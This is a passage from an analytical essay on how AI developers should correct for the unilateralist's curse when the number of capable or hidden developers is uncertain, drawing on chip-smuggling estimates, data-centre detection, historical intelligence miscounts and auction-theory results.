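The estimate has a wide range because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling had been discovered. It made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which agree reasonably well, although the methods share some sources. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

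China's total AI compute limits how large a secret state programme could have been. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents are about a third of that total, which implies that the country had about two million at the end of 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. A secret programme would have had to share this compute with every Chinese company and university. It could still have been large, but it could hardly have matched the leading American laboratories without leaving other Chinese developers visibly short of chips.

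Another approach is to look for data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI finds them by combining satellite images with building permits and other public documents. As of November 2025, its map covered about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. The researchers had concentrated on the largest sites, so the other 85% is not necessarily hidden. But many smaller data centres may never appear in the news or in any database, and together they could hold a lot of compute.

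Smaller data centres are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This figure comes from a single analysis, in which a program for recognising data centres found every one above that size and missed all four below it. Looking for smaller data centres also means checking many more sites. Worldwide, between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

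Those limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out even a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using public sources, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to other methods and rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as unclear.

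### Why a bound on chips is not a count of actors

Even if the figure of a million missing chips were exact, a developer would not know how many hidden actors to add to its count. The chips could all belong to one programme or be split among a hundred. They could also belong to ordinary businesses whose purchases nobody has traced, in which case they would add no hidden actors.

The table shows how much the number of capable developers depends on the capability. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the calculation assumes that H100s in a cluster achieve 20% of that speed.

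| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Clusters a million could fill | Time for a 10^25 FLOP run | Time to match Grok 4 | Satellite detection without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 months | 40 years | Unreliable |
| 10,000 | 100 | 29 days | 4 years | Mostly reliable |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3 days | 5 months | Reliable |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 7 hours | 15 days | Reliable |

Suppose a developer counts twelve visible actors, including itself, and worries about rivals that could match Grok 4 in five months. The missing chips could supply at most ten more, so the total lies between 12 and 22. If a run of 10^25 FLOP within a month is enough for the step it has in mind, the missing chips could supply about a hundred more actors. Both figures are extreme cases that assume the chips are divided as evenly as possible. The satellite evidence also makes a hundred undetected clusters of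 that size unlikely, unless most of their owners are hiding them.

The available evidence on chip smuggling suggests a mix of large and small buyers. One American indictment concerns $2.5 billion of servers sold to a single intermediary. Epoch AI also cites reporters who found more than 70 distributors in China, many selling dozens of chips a month, and a vendor whose customers ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A buyer with 300 chips could not train a leading model, but might well be able to run or modify one.

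The bound also misses actors that rent their chips. A secret programme that did so would use chips with a known owner, so it would not show up among the missing million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips, and according to the post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. Chinese customers can generally rent chips abroad without breaking American export rules.

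Figures from Epoch AI suggest that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together used between a third and a half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest goes to ordinary business, such as choosing advertisements and recommending videos. Outsiders often cannot tell who is using a particular data centre, because cloud companies keep some of their contracts secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without better tracking of customers, even the US government cannot know what China does with its computing power.

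For steps that require no training, such as publishing stolen weights, chip accounting provides hardly any limit.

### Two miscounted weapons programmes

Governments have both overestimated and underestimated secret programmes by wide margins. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for the deaths. Western intelligence agencies were suspicious but badly underestimated the programme. They learned its real scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

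American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country, found no stockpiles, and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

An earlier undercount contributed to this overcount. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had discovered an Iraqi nuclear programme much larger than outsiders had realised. A decade later, analysts tended to take missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. (The Allies had also overestimated Germany's atomic bomb project during the Second World War.)

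A developer might wrongly assume that there are no hidden actors because it has seen none, or wrongly treat every gap in the chip accounts as a secret laboratory. Two cases are too few to show which error is more common, and both concern the size or existence of a single country's programme, not the number of programmes in the world. Large AI projects should also be easier to find than biological ones because they need many chips from few suppliers, though this advantage shrinks as the necessary cluster gets smaller. The decisive evidence in the Soviet case came from a person inside the programme, which is some reason to value the whistleblowers and interviews that Baker and colleagues discuss, although their effectiveness is uncertain.

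### Rising and falling costs

All these counts change over time, and how they change depends on the step. Training the most capable model keeps getting more expensive. According to Epoch AI, the compute used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also found that spending on hardware for the largest training run was roughly tripling each year, and projected that this hardware would cost $200 billion by 2030 if the trend continued. Few organisations could pay that. The number of models trained each year with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run has grown by only 11% a year, and in a typical year since 2010 there were three.

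Matching an existing capability, on the other hand, keeps getting cheaper, partly because hardware does. In Epoch AI's projection, the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, while spending grows by a factor of about 3. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from better hardware and longer training runs. A reasonable guess for hardware alone is 1.4, which would halve the price of a given amount of compute in two years.

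The other reason is that better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute required for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the requirement falls eightfold in two years. Combined with cheaper hardware, this reduces the cost of reaching a fixed capability by a factor of 16 over the same period.

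Epoch AI reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Suppose it cost $40 million and ten organisations could have afforded it. After two years, matching it would cost $2.5 million. The number of organisations that could afford this depends on how many have smaller budgets. If that number doubles whenever the price halves, it rises from 10 to 160, but if each halving adds only about 40%, it rises to 40. Meanwhile, spending on the largest training run would have grown ninefold.

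Either figure could be far off. Ho and colleagues' range for algorithmic progress implies a fall in cost of between about 7-fold and 56-fold. Budgets for AI are also growing, which would raise the number of capable developers further. But a new entrant needs skilled staff as well as money, and may not have access to improvements that leading companies keep secret.

Discussions of AI costs sometimes cite a much faster decline. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. That price affects how many actors can afford to use a capable model on a large scale once they have one, but it does not measure the cost of training one.

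Falling compute requirements also make hidden actors harder to find. Suppose a dangerous model currently takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train in a reasonable time. If the requirement halves every eight months, it falls to 10,000 in a little over two years. A hidden programme would then need only a facility at the lower limit of reliable satellite detection. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this makes finding hidden capacity the part of enforcing an AI agreement that is likely to fail first.

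## Correcting for a range of possible counts

If a developer can narrow the actor count only to a range, it is usually a mistake to put the average of that range into the formula for a known count. Suppose there is either one capable developer or nine, with equal probability, for an average of five. When signals are right 75% of the time, the rule for exactly five developers is to act on 43% of favourable signals. If every developer follows that rule, the expected loss is 0.364. If they all ignore the curse and act on every favourable signal, the expected loss is 0.356, so using the average in this case is slightly worse than making no correction.

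### The condition for the best threshold

The threshold model shows where averaging goes wrong. For a known count, Bostrom and colleagues choose the common threshold T that maximises the average of V · [1 − F(T − V)^N], where V is the true value of the step and F(T − V) is the chance that one developer's estimate falls below T. When N is uncertain, the developers should maximise the average over N as well as over V. (This assumes that the count has nothing to do with how dangerous the step is, which may not be true.)

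A small increase in T raises F(T − V)^N at the rate

N · f(T − V) · F(T − V)^(N−1),

where f is the density of the errors. At the best threshold, a small change in T makes no difference on average. The condition is therefore

average over N of { N · E[V · f(T − V) · F(T − V)^(N−1)] } = 0,

where E is the average over the possible values of V.

A small change in T matters only when one developer's estimate lies right at the threshold and the other N − 1 estimates all fall below it. The three factors after V are the density f(T − V) of an estimate at the threshold, the probability F(T − V)^(N−1) that the others fall below it, and N, because any of the developers could be the one at the threshold.

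If the developers know the number of capable developers, N, the factor N is a constant and cancels out, but otherwise it stays in the condition and gives larger values of N more weight. The factor F(T − V)^(N−1) has the opposite effect because it shrinks as N grows. The average of N does not appear in the condition.

When V and the errors both follow the standard normal distribution, the best threshold is zero for one developer, about 1.13 for five and about 1.46 for nine. If there are equally likely to be one or nine developers, solving the condition numerically gives a threshold of about 1.0, the same as for exactly four. Developers who used the average count of five would set their threshold at about 1.13 and be a little too cautious.

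Auction theorists have found the same two weights. *Information Aggregation in Auctions with an Unknown Number of Bidders* (Harstad, Pekeč and Tsetlin, 2005) studies auctions in which the highest bidders each win one of several identical objects. They show that if there is an equilibrium in which higher estimates lead to higher bids, each bid is a weighted average of the bids that would be right for each possible number of bidders. The weight on a number is its prior probability, multiplied by the number and by the likelihood that, with that many bidders, the bidder is on the boundary between winning and losing.

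Using the average number of bidders does give the right bid in one of their examples. Each object has either four or eight bidders, with equal probability, and errors are spread evenly over an interval of length 1. A bidder should bid 1/4 below its estimate if it knows there are four bidders, and 3/8 below if it knows there are eight. If it doesn't know which, it should bid 1/3 below, which is also the right bid for six. With evenly spread errors, the likelihood of being on the boundary is the same for both numbers, so each is weighted only by its size. Eight therefore gets twice the weight of four, and the weighted average of 1/4 and 3/8 is 1/3. The match with the bid for six is a coincidence of the evenly spread errors.

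Using the average count can also mislead in contests, where people put in effort to win a prize. Kahana and Klunover's *A note on Poisson contests* shows that, under fairly general conditions, contestants who are unsure how many are competing put in less total effort than they would if the number were fixed at its average.

### Why a developer should weight counts by their size

The factor N also follows from what a developer should believe. In *Random-Player Games*, Milchtaich imagines a game that has either a single player or a million identical players. An outsider gives each possibility a 50% chance, but a player should put the odds that it has company at a million to one. If the game were set up a thousand times, about 500 games would have one player each and about 500 would have a million, so only about 500 of the roughly 500 million players would be alone.

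This shift toward larger counts is called size bias. An actor is more likely to come from a large pool than from a small one, so its presence is evidence that the pool is large. Milchtaich argues that standard models omit this effect because they assign each player beliefs in every state of the world, including states in which that player doesn't exist.

The rule is simple when all players are alike. As Zeng (2026), in *Identity-Compatible Auctions*, states it, a player's probability for a count of n is

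n × (prior probability of n) / (average count).

In the case of one developer or nine, each developer should therefore put the chance of nine at 90%. It also follows that the number of *other* developers it should expect is

average count − 1 + variance / average count.

If there are exactly five developers, the variance is zero and each developer expects four others. If there are equally likely to be one or nine, the average is still five but the variance is 16, so each developer expects 7.2 others.

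Someone who doubts that a developer's own existence is evidence about the number of developers still needs the factor N when choosing a rule for all developers to follow, because the rule will govern nine decisions if there are nine developers and only one if there is one. But a developer that has already weighted the counts by size in forming its beliefs should consider only the effects of its own decision, or it will apply the factor twice.

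### The Poisson exception

Size bias has no effect on the expected number of *others* when the count follows a Poisson distribution. This distribution arises when many organisations each have a small, independent chance of being capable. Suppose a thousand organisations each have a 0.5% chance, so that five are capable on average. An organisation that finds it is capable learns nothing about the other 999, so it still expects about five of them to be capable. Its estimate of the total rises from five to about six only because it now counts itself.

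Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, calls this property environmental equivalence, meaning that a player's beliefs about the other players match an outsider's beliefs about all the players. He proved that only Poisson games have both this property and independence between the numbers of players who choose each action. Milchtaich extended the analysis to a broader class of games and found that environmental equivalence still holds only in the Poisson case, even without the independence condition.

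AI developers are unlikely to become capable independently in this way. A leak of model weights or a published improvement in training methods could make dozens of organisations capable at once, while without such an event there might be only two or three. The variance of the count is then larger than its average, so a capable developer should expect there to be more other capable developers than an outsider would expect in total.

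### A laboratory that would exist anyway

The size rule assumes that the developer is like any other member of the pool. Suppose instead that a famous laboratory certainly exists, and that there are either no hidden laboratories or eight, with equal probability. The famous laboratory would exist in either case, so it learns nothing about the others from its own existence and should keep its estimate that they exist at 50%. Any hidden laboratory that understands the situation knows that all nine exist.

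Milchtaich's model allows players to have different beliefs about the number and types of the other players. They all share the same beliefs only if chance assigns each player its type independently. He also proves that if potential players have fixed identities that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there is no upper limit on how many will take part, they cannot all have the same beliefs about the number of others.

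This changes the formula as well as the beliefs. If the famous laboratory can choose its own threshold, that threshold applies to only one developer, so the factor N drops out of the laboratory's condition. Zeng quotes Myerson's remark that uncertainty about the population "forces us to treat players symmetrically", but everyone knows about the famous laboratory and can treat it differently. In the example above, the hidden laboratories would do best to leave the decision to the famous one, just as developers should leave it to a stubborn developer they know about.

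A real developer can ask whether it would still have the capability if there were few hidden actors. One of the largest AI companies probably would, so the size rule largely doesn't apply to it. But if a small company has just found a way to build a dangerous model for a few million dollars, others of its size probably could too, and its own success should raise its estimate of how many have.

### Being decisive as evidence of a small count

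A decisive developer that knows the count can infer that every other developer declined to take the step, but if the count is unknown, there may have been no others to decline. The fact that no one else took the step is then partly evidence that the count is small, which makes it weaker evidence against the step. The factor F(T − V)^(N−1) accounts for this effect.

To find the size of the effect in the example with 75% signals, suppose a developer expects four others on average, after any adjustment for size bias, and they all follow their own signals. Each of them holds back with probability 0.75 if the step is bad and 0.25 if it is good.

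If there are exactly four other developers, their silence counts against the step by 81 to 1, while the developer's own favourable signal counts only 3 to 1 in favour.

If the number of others is Poisson with an average of four, the number who receive favourable signals is also Poisson, with an average of one if the step is bad and three if it is good. The probability that none of them acts is therefore e^(−1) if the step is bad and e^(−3) if it is good. Inaction by all of them is e^2, or about 7.4, times as likely if the step is bad, which is still strong enough evidence to outweigh one favourable signal.

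Suppose it is equally likely that there are eight other capable developers or none. If there are none, silence is certain whether the step is good or bad. If there are eight, the probability of silence is 10% for a bad step and almost zero for a good one. Averaged over the two cases, the probability is 55% for a bad step and 50% for a good one. Silence is therefore evidence against the step by only 1.1 to 1, and a developer with a favourable signal should act.

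This last case describes the famous laboratory. A developer that could have been any member of a pool of either one or nine should give 90% of the weight to a pool of nine. Silence is then evidence against the step by 1.9 to 1, which is still weaker than the developer's own signal in favour.

The Poisson case also leads to a simple rule. If the others act on a share s of favourable signals and their expected number is m, silence counts against the step by e^(sm/2) to 1. This exactly balances a favourable signal when

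s = 2 ln 3 / m, or about 2.2 / m.

When the count N is known, the best s is approximately 2.2/N. For a Poisson count with an average of at least 2.2, the best s is exactly 2.2 divided by that average. Using the average count therefore works when the uncertainty comes from many small independent chances, but fails when the count could be either very small or very large.

### The winner's blessing

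The same inference has surprising effects in auctions. In *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, Lauermann and Speit (2023) studied an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The object's value is either high or low and is the same for every bidder. Each bidder has a private signal about the value, and the number of bidders follows a Poisson distribution.

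When the number of bidders is known, winning with a lower bid is worse news about the value, because a low bid wins only if everyone else was even more pessimistic. Lauermann and Speit find that when the number is unknown, winning is bad news mainly for bids in the middle. The highest possible bid beats every rival whatever their signals, so the winner learns nothing about the value. The lowest bid wins only if there are no rivals, so the winner again learns nothing, because the number of bidders is unrelated to the value. Winning with a low bid is therefore much better news than winning with a middling one, an effect they call the "winner's blessing".

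This upsets the standard result that bidders with better signals bid more. When the average number of bidders is large enough, no equilibrium has that property. In Lauermann and Speit's numerical example, such an equilibrium exists with an average of five bidders but not with an average of nine. The problem also arises when the number of bidders doesn't follow a Poisson distribution. In another of Harstad and colleagues' examples, the number of bidders is equally likely to be two or some larger number, and the standard equilibrium disappears once the larger number reaches six.

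Lauermann and Speit find that large auctions have no equilibrium if bids can be any amount of money. Bidders with moderately weak signals want to bid the same amount, because they are more likely to win a tie when there are few rivals. Bidders with weaker signals want to make the highest possible bid below that amount, but no such bid exists. If bids must be in fixed steps, such as whole cents, an equilibrium exists, and bidders with weak signals bunch on two neighbouring bids.

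The missing equilibria depend on the auction having a price, a rule for breaking ties, and bids that can be arbitrarily close together. Developers who share a goal and are deciding whether to take a step have none of these, and they always have at least one equilibrium, the best common rule. The inference also applies to these developers. Lauermann and Speit attribute it to uncertainty about the number of participants in general, and show that it survives in a large enough auction even if there are always at least two bidders.

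The choice of a Poisson distribution for the number of bidders may understate how much the effect matters. A Poisson count stays relatively close to its average as the average grows, so in large auctions the winner's signal is almost always in the range where bidding is normal. If the number of bidders is equally likely to be n or n², the effect applies to bids that often win. With 10 or 100 bidders, winning is especially bad news for a bidder whose signal is 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and such a bidder wins 44% of the time. Estimates of the number of hidden AI developers may vary this widely, since for some steps the unaccounted-for chips could be enough for anywhere from zero to about a hundred developers.

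Lauermann and Speit also describe an auction that uses this inference. The price falls and then rises, and any bidder can stop it at any time and buy the object. A bidder still waiting late in the auction is willing to pay more, because the long silence suggests that there are no rivals rather than that they are all pessimistic. In one example, where the object is worth either 0 or 1, this raises the seller's expected revenue from 0.433 to 0.439.

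A developer might reason similarly about a step that nobody has taken, though it has been possible for years. If most capable developers would have received some favourable evidence and acted on it by now, the fact that none has suggests that there are few of them. But inaction is only weak evidence about their number if they are all very cautious.

### One developer or nine

How much a developer can learn from the fact that no one else has acted therefore depends on how readily the others act. This can lead to more than one equilibrium, as it does when there could be either one developer or nine.

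Suppose all developers act on a share s of favourable signals. A developer with a favourable signal starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the step is good. It gives the larger count nine times the weight of the smaller, and if there are nine developers, the other eight must all hold back for its choice to be decisive. The odds that the step is good are then

3 × [1 + 9(1 − 0.75s)^8] / [1 + 9(1 − 0.25s)^8].

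The developer should act if the odds are above 1 and hold back if they are below 1. The table shows how the developer's inferences change as the others become more willing to act, and the expected loss if all developers use the same s.

| Share of favourable signals acted on (s) | Chance of nine, given a favourable signal and a decisive choice | How strongly silence counts against the step | Expected loss |
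|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 77% | 2.0 to 1 | 0.375 |
| 0.35 | 62% | 3.0 to 1 | 0.363 |
| 0.50 | 48% | 3.4 to 1 | 0.366 |
| 0.66 | 36% | 3.0 to 1 | 0.369 |
| 1.00 | 18% | 1.9 to 1 | 0.356 |

As s rises from zero, the other developers' inaction at first becomes stronger evidence against the step, because developers with favourable signals would be more likely to have acted. Beyond about s = 0.5 it becomes weaker evidence, as with the winner's blessing in auctions, because the most likely explanation is then that there are no other capable developers.

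The best common rule is to follow one's own signal, which gives an expected loss of 0.356. This rule is an equilibrium because, when the others follow it, a developer with a favourable signal has odds of 1.6 to 1 that the step is good, and so has a clear reason to act. But s = 0.35 is also an equilibrium, with a slightly higher expected loss of 0.363. At that value, the other developers' silence exactly cancels the favourable signal, so no developer can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The two also balance near s = 0.66, where the expected loss is 0.369.

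*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain this pattern. It studies games in which all players receive the same payoff, and proves that if identical players cannot do better by all making the same small change, no single player can gain by any change, large or small. The theorem assumes a fixed set of players, which can be met here by treating nine potential developers as the players and letting chance make either all of them capable or only one, picked at random. Following one's own signal and acting on 35% of favourable signals are both local optima in this game, so both are equilibria.

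The converse does not hold. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two taxis that must go to the same place to pick up a large group, with one group waiting at home and another at work. If each taxi tosses a coin, neither can improve the outcome by changing its own choice, so this is an equilibrium. It is also the worst rule that both could follow, because they go to different places half the time. The equilibrium near s = 0.66 is similar, in that developers would do better if they all acted slightly more often or if they all acted slightly less often.

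Developers who start at s = 0.35 would therefore not reach the best rule by small steps. If they all acted more often, the expected loss would rise until s passed 0.66 and then fall. They could reduce the loss slightly if one acted more often and another less. Emmons and colleagues prove that such uneven changes generally help when a local optimum involves chance, but not when it is deterministic.

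Small changes in the assumptions can remove the advantage of following one's own signal. If the chance of nine developers rises from 50% to just above 52%, the best common rule changes from acting on every favourable signal to acting on about a third of them. The advantage also depends on the two mistakes being equally bad. If all developers follow their own signals, 59% of bad steps are taken and 12.5% of good ones are missed. If they act on only 35% of favourable signals (s = 0.35), 33% of bad steps are taken and 40% of good ones are missed. The more cautious rule is therefore better if taking a bad step is even about 5% worse than missing a good one. The example doesn't justify ignoring the curse for steps that could cause a catastrophe.

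The sudden jump comes partly from the crude signals. If developers don't know whether there are one or nine of them but have the graded estimates of the threshold model, the only solution is a threshold of about 1.0. They should still correct for the curse, but less than if they knew there were nine.

### The value of knowing the count

If developers knew whether there were one or nine of them, a lone developer would follow its own signal, with an expected loss of 0.25. Nine developers would each act on 24% of favourable signals, with an expected loss of 0.297. The average of these losses is 0.274, about 0.08 lower than the 0.356 expected when developers don't know the count.

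All of this gain comes from the case with nine developers. When developers don't know how many of them there are, the best common rule is already right for a lone developer, but it leads nine developers to take a bad step 92% of the time. If they knew there were nine, that rate would fall to 43%.

The next table compares four distributions of the count, each with an average of five. The third column applies if the other developers follow their own signals. The last column gives the expected loss if all developers learn the count before choosing s.

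| Distribution of the count | Others a developer should expect | How strongly silence counts against the step | Best common s | Expected loss | Expected loss if the count is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five | 4 | 81 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Four or six | 4.2 | 46 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Poisson | 5 | 12 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.308 | 0.284 |
| One or nine | 7.2 | 1.9 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.356 | 0.274 |

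As the count becomes more uncertain, a developer should expect more rivals, but their silence is weaker evidence about the step. These effects almost cancel in the first three rows, where the rule for exactly five developers is close to the best one, but not in the last row.

Moderate uncertainty therefore does little harm in this example. Developers who cannot tell whether there are four of them or six lose less than 0.01, and they lose about 0.02 if the count follows a Poisson distribution. If the count could be either one or nine, they lose 0.08, which is nearly as much as the 0.09 that five developers gain by correcting for a count they know. An intelligence agency or a research group with limited resources would help most by finding out whether there are many hidden developers or almost none, because the exact number matters much less.

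## What wrong and differing counts cost

Early American auctions of offshore oil leases may show what happens when bidders expect too few rivals. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found in 1987 that tracts with seven or more bidders lost money on average. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, discuss two explanations. The companies may have corrected too little for the winner's curse when they faced many rivals. Or they may have corrected properly for the number of rivals they expected, but expected too few on these tracts. Hendricks and colleagues preferred the second explanation. Most tracts drew fewer than six bids, so a company that expected the usual number would have bid too much for the popular ones.

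### When every developer makes the same mistake

Suppose there are ten capable developers with the same 75% signals, and the two mistakes are equally bad. All ten use the rule for a known count, but the count they use may be wrong. The table shows the results.

| Count that all ten believe | Share of favourable signals acted on (s) | Someone takes a bad step | Everyone misses a good step | Expected loss |
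|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.00 | 94% | Almost 0% | 0.472 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 68% | 2% | 0.349 |
| 10 (correct) | 0.22 | 43% | 17% | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 24% | 43% | 0.334 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 13% | 66% | 0.393 |

If ten developers correct for the curse using the right count, the expected loss falls by about 0.17. If they believe there are five of them, they still get about 70% of that benefit, and if they believe there are twenty, they get about 80%. Correcting with a count that is wrong by a factor of two is therefore much better than not correcting. Overcounting would do more harm than ignoring the curse only if they believed there were about 185 of them or more.

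Halving the count causes a larger loss than doubling it (0.051 against 0.035), even though the two mistakes are equally bad here, because s is roughly 2.2 divided by the count. Halving the count therefore raises s by 0.21, while doubling it lowers s by only 0.11.

The gap widens if taking a bad step is worse than missing a good one. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* gives a general formula that covers this case. If taking a bad step is twice as bad as missing a good one, a decisive developer needs odds of 2 to 1 that the step is good, and ten developers should each act on only 9% of favourable signals. Their expected loss is then 0.452. Believing there are five developers adds about 0.037 to this loss, and believing there are twenty adds about 0.011.

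Overcounting does so little harm in this case because it can only push developers towards never acting. They would then miss every good step, but their expected loss would be 0.500, only 0.048 more than the best they can do. Undercounting pushes them towards acting on every favourable signal, which has an expected loss of 0.944.

In this example, the number of developers stops mattering if a bad step does at least three times as much harm as a good step does good. A favourable signal gives odds of only 3 to 1 that the step is good, so even a lone developer has no reason to act, and a developer that wouldn't act even if it were the only one doesn't need to know how many others there are. In practice some evidence is stronger than a single favourable signal, and a developer with such evidence needs a count again.

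### One missed rival

An accurate count of developers matters most when there are few of them. In the threshold model of Bostrom and colleagues, the best threshold is zero for one developer, 0.54 for two and 1 for four, so adding a second developer raises it about as much as adding the next two. The next table uses that model to show how much a wrong count lowers expected value. For comparison, developers who knew the true value of every step would achieve an expected value of 0.40.

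| Actual count | Count that all believe | Threshold used | Expected value | Lost through the wrong count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.282 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.324 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.305 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.262 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.220 | 0.062 |

Two developers who each believe they are alone achieve 0.282, the same as a lone developer, so they gain nothing from having twice as much evidence. With the right threshold they would achieve 0.308, so they lose 0.026. Four developers who each miss one of their three rivals lose 0.004, about a seventh as much.

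A company that has just reached a new capability and thinks it is alone has the most to gain from checking for a single rival, though it may also have the least reason to look. It would lose 0.020 by believing in a rival that doesn't exist, slightly less than two developers lose by overlooking each other.

The example with 75% signals doesn't show this effect. Because it has only two possible signals, a developer should act on every favourable one whether it is alone or has one rival, so overlooking the first rival doesn't make its decision worse.

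### When developers disagree about the count

Developers who estimate the count separately will probably reach different answers. Suppose five of the ten developers believe the count is five and the other five believe it is twenty. The first group acts on 43% of favourable signals and the second on 11%. The chance that somebody takes a bad step is then 51%, compared with 43% when everyone has the correct count.

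The five developers with low counts account for about four fifths of the group's readiness to act. In about 85% of cases where someone takes a bad step, at least one of these five has taken it. This adds a second selection effect to the unilateralist's curse. Under the curse, the developer with the most favourable evidence tends to decide for everyone. When developers disagree about the count, that developer also tends to be one that underestimates how many others there are.

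The average of the ten developers' counts is 12.5, which is too high, but together they act as if they all believed there were eight. Low counts have more influence because s is roughly proportional to one divided by the count, so the group acts on the harmonic mean of five and twenty, which is eight. The effect grows as the counts differ more. If half the developers believed there were a quarter of the true number and half believed there were four times the true number, together they would act as if they all believed there were slightly less than half the true number.

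But the total loss hardly changes, rising from 0.298 to 0.300, because the group also misses fewer good steps. If a bad step is weighted twice as heavily as a missed good one, the loss rises only from 0.452 to 0.453. The low and high counts mostly offset each other here, so the group's overall readiness to act changes little, and small changes in readiness near the best common rule have little effect on the loss. The next table compares this case with ones in which the counts don't offset each other.

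| What the ten developers believe | Someone takes a bad step | Everyone misses a good step | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All believe ten | 43% | 17% | 0.298 |
| Five believe five, five believe twenty | 51% | 9% | 0.300 |
| Five believe five, five believe ten | 57% | 6% | 0.315 |
| One makes no correction, nine believe ten | 55% | 5% | 0.298 |
| Two make no correction, eight believe ten | 64% | 2% | 0.328 |
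| Five make no correction, five believe ten | 82% | Almost 0% | 0.410 |

Armstrong's proof implies that the expected loss stays the same if one developer ignores the curse. Bad steps become more common, but missed opportunities become rarer. If a second developer also ignores the curse, the expected loss rises. Disagreement about the number of capable developers is therefore fairly harmless if some developers overestimate it and others underestimate it, but more harmful if most underestimate it.

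A shared public estimate of the count would end the disagreement but could leave the ten developers worse off. If it were wrong by a factor of two, they would lose 0.035 or 0.051, depending on the direction of the error. They lose only 0.002 when their own estimates are wrong by the same factor but in both directions. An outside body would do more good by publishing a range and the evidence behind it than a single figure, unless that figure were much more accurate than the developers' own.

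These calculations also assume that developers with low counts are no more likely than others to receive favourable signals. That may be too optimistic, because a company that is overconfident about its technical lead could easily be overconfident about its model's safety too. The two selection effects would then reinforce each other.

### Who can see whom

There is reason to expect counts to be too low, because hidden developers can mostly see public ones but not the reverse. A secret programme can read what public laboratories publish and download any weights they release, but those laboratories cannot do the same to it. Similarly, the staff of *The Progressive* knew that several governments had the hydrogen bomb, while those governments had no particular reason to include a magazine in their own counts.

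Auction theorists have modelled bidders who differ in this way. In *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants*, Leyton-Brown, Tennenholtz and colleagues study bidding rings, groups of bidders who secretly agree that only one of them will make a serious bid. They criticise earlier work for assuming that outsiders know how many bids a ring has suppressed, since rings are secret. In their model, each member knows how many bidders are in its ring, while outsiders know only the probability of each ring size.

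One of their examples is an auction of computer time to large organisations. Each organisation is equally likely to have one, two or three campuses that want the time, but submits only one bid. Suppose three organisations take part. A campus in an organisation with three interested campuses knows about those three and expects four more in the other two organisations, or seven in all. A campus that is the only interested campus in its organisation expects five. Both see the same three bids and reason correctly, but their estimates differ.

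In another example, between two and four bidders arrive in random order and drop sealed bids into a glass box, so each can see how many envelopes are already in it. The first bidder learns nothing about how many will follow, but the fourth knows that there are exactly four. A secret programme that starts after the public laboratories and can see them all is in much the same position as the fourth bidder.

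Each of these bidders has a private value for the item, so they face no winner's curse, and having more rivals is only a reason to bid higher. The fourth bidder may therefore pay more than an earlier bidder with a higher valuation would have paid. For example, a bidder who arrives fourth with a valuation of 0.90 pays 0.675, while one who arrived second with a valuation of 1 would have paid 0.639. For a developer, knowing about more rivals is instead a reason for caution.

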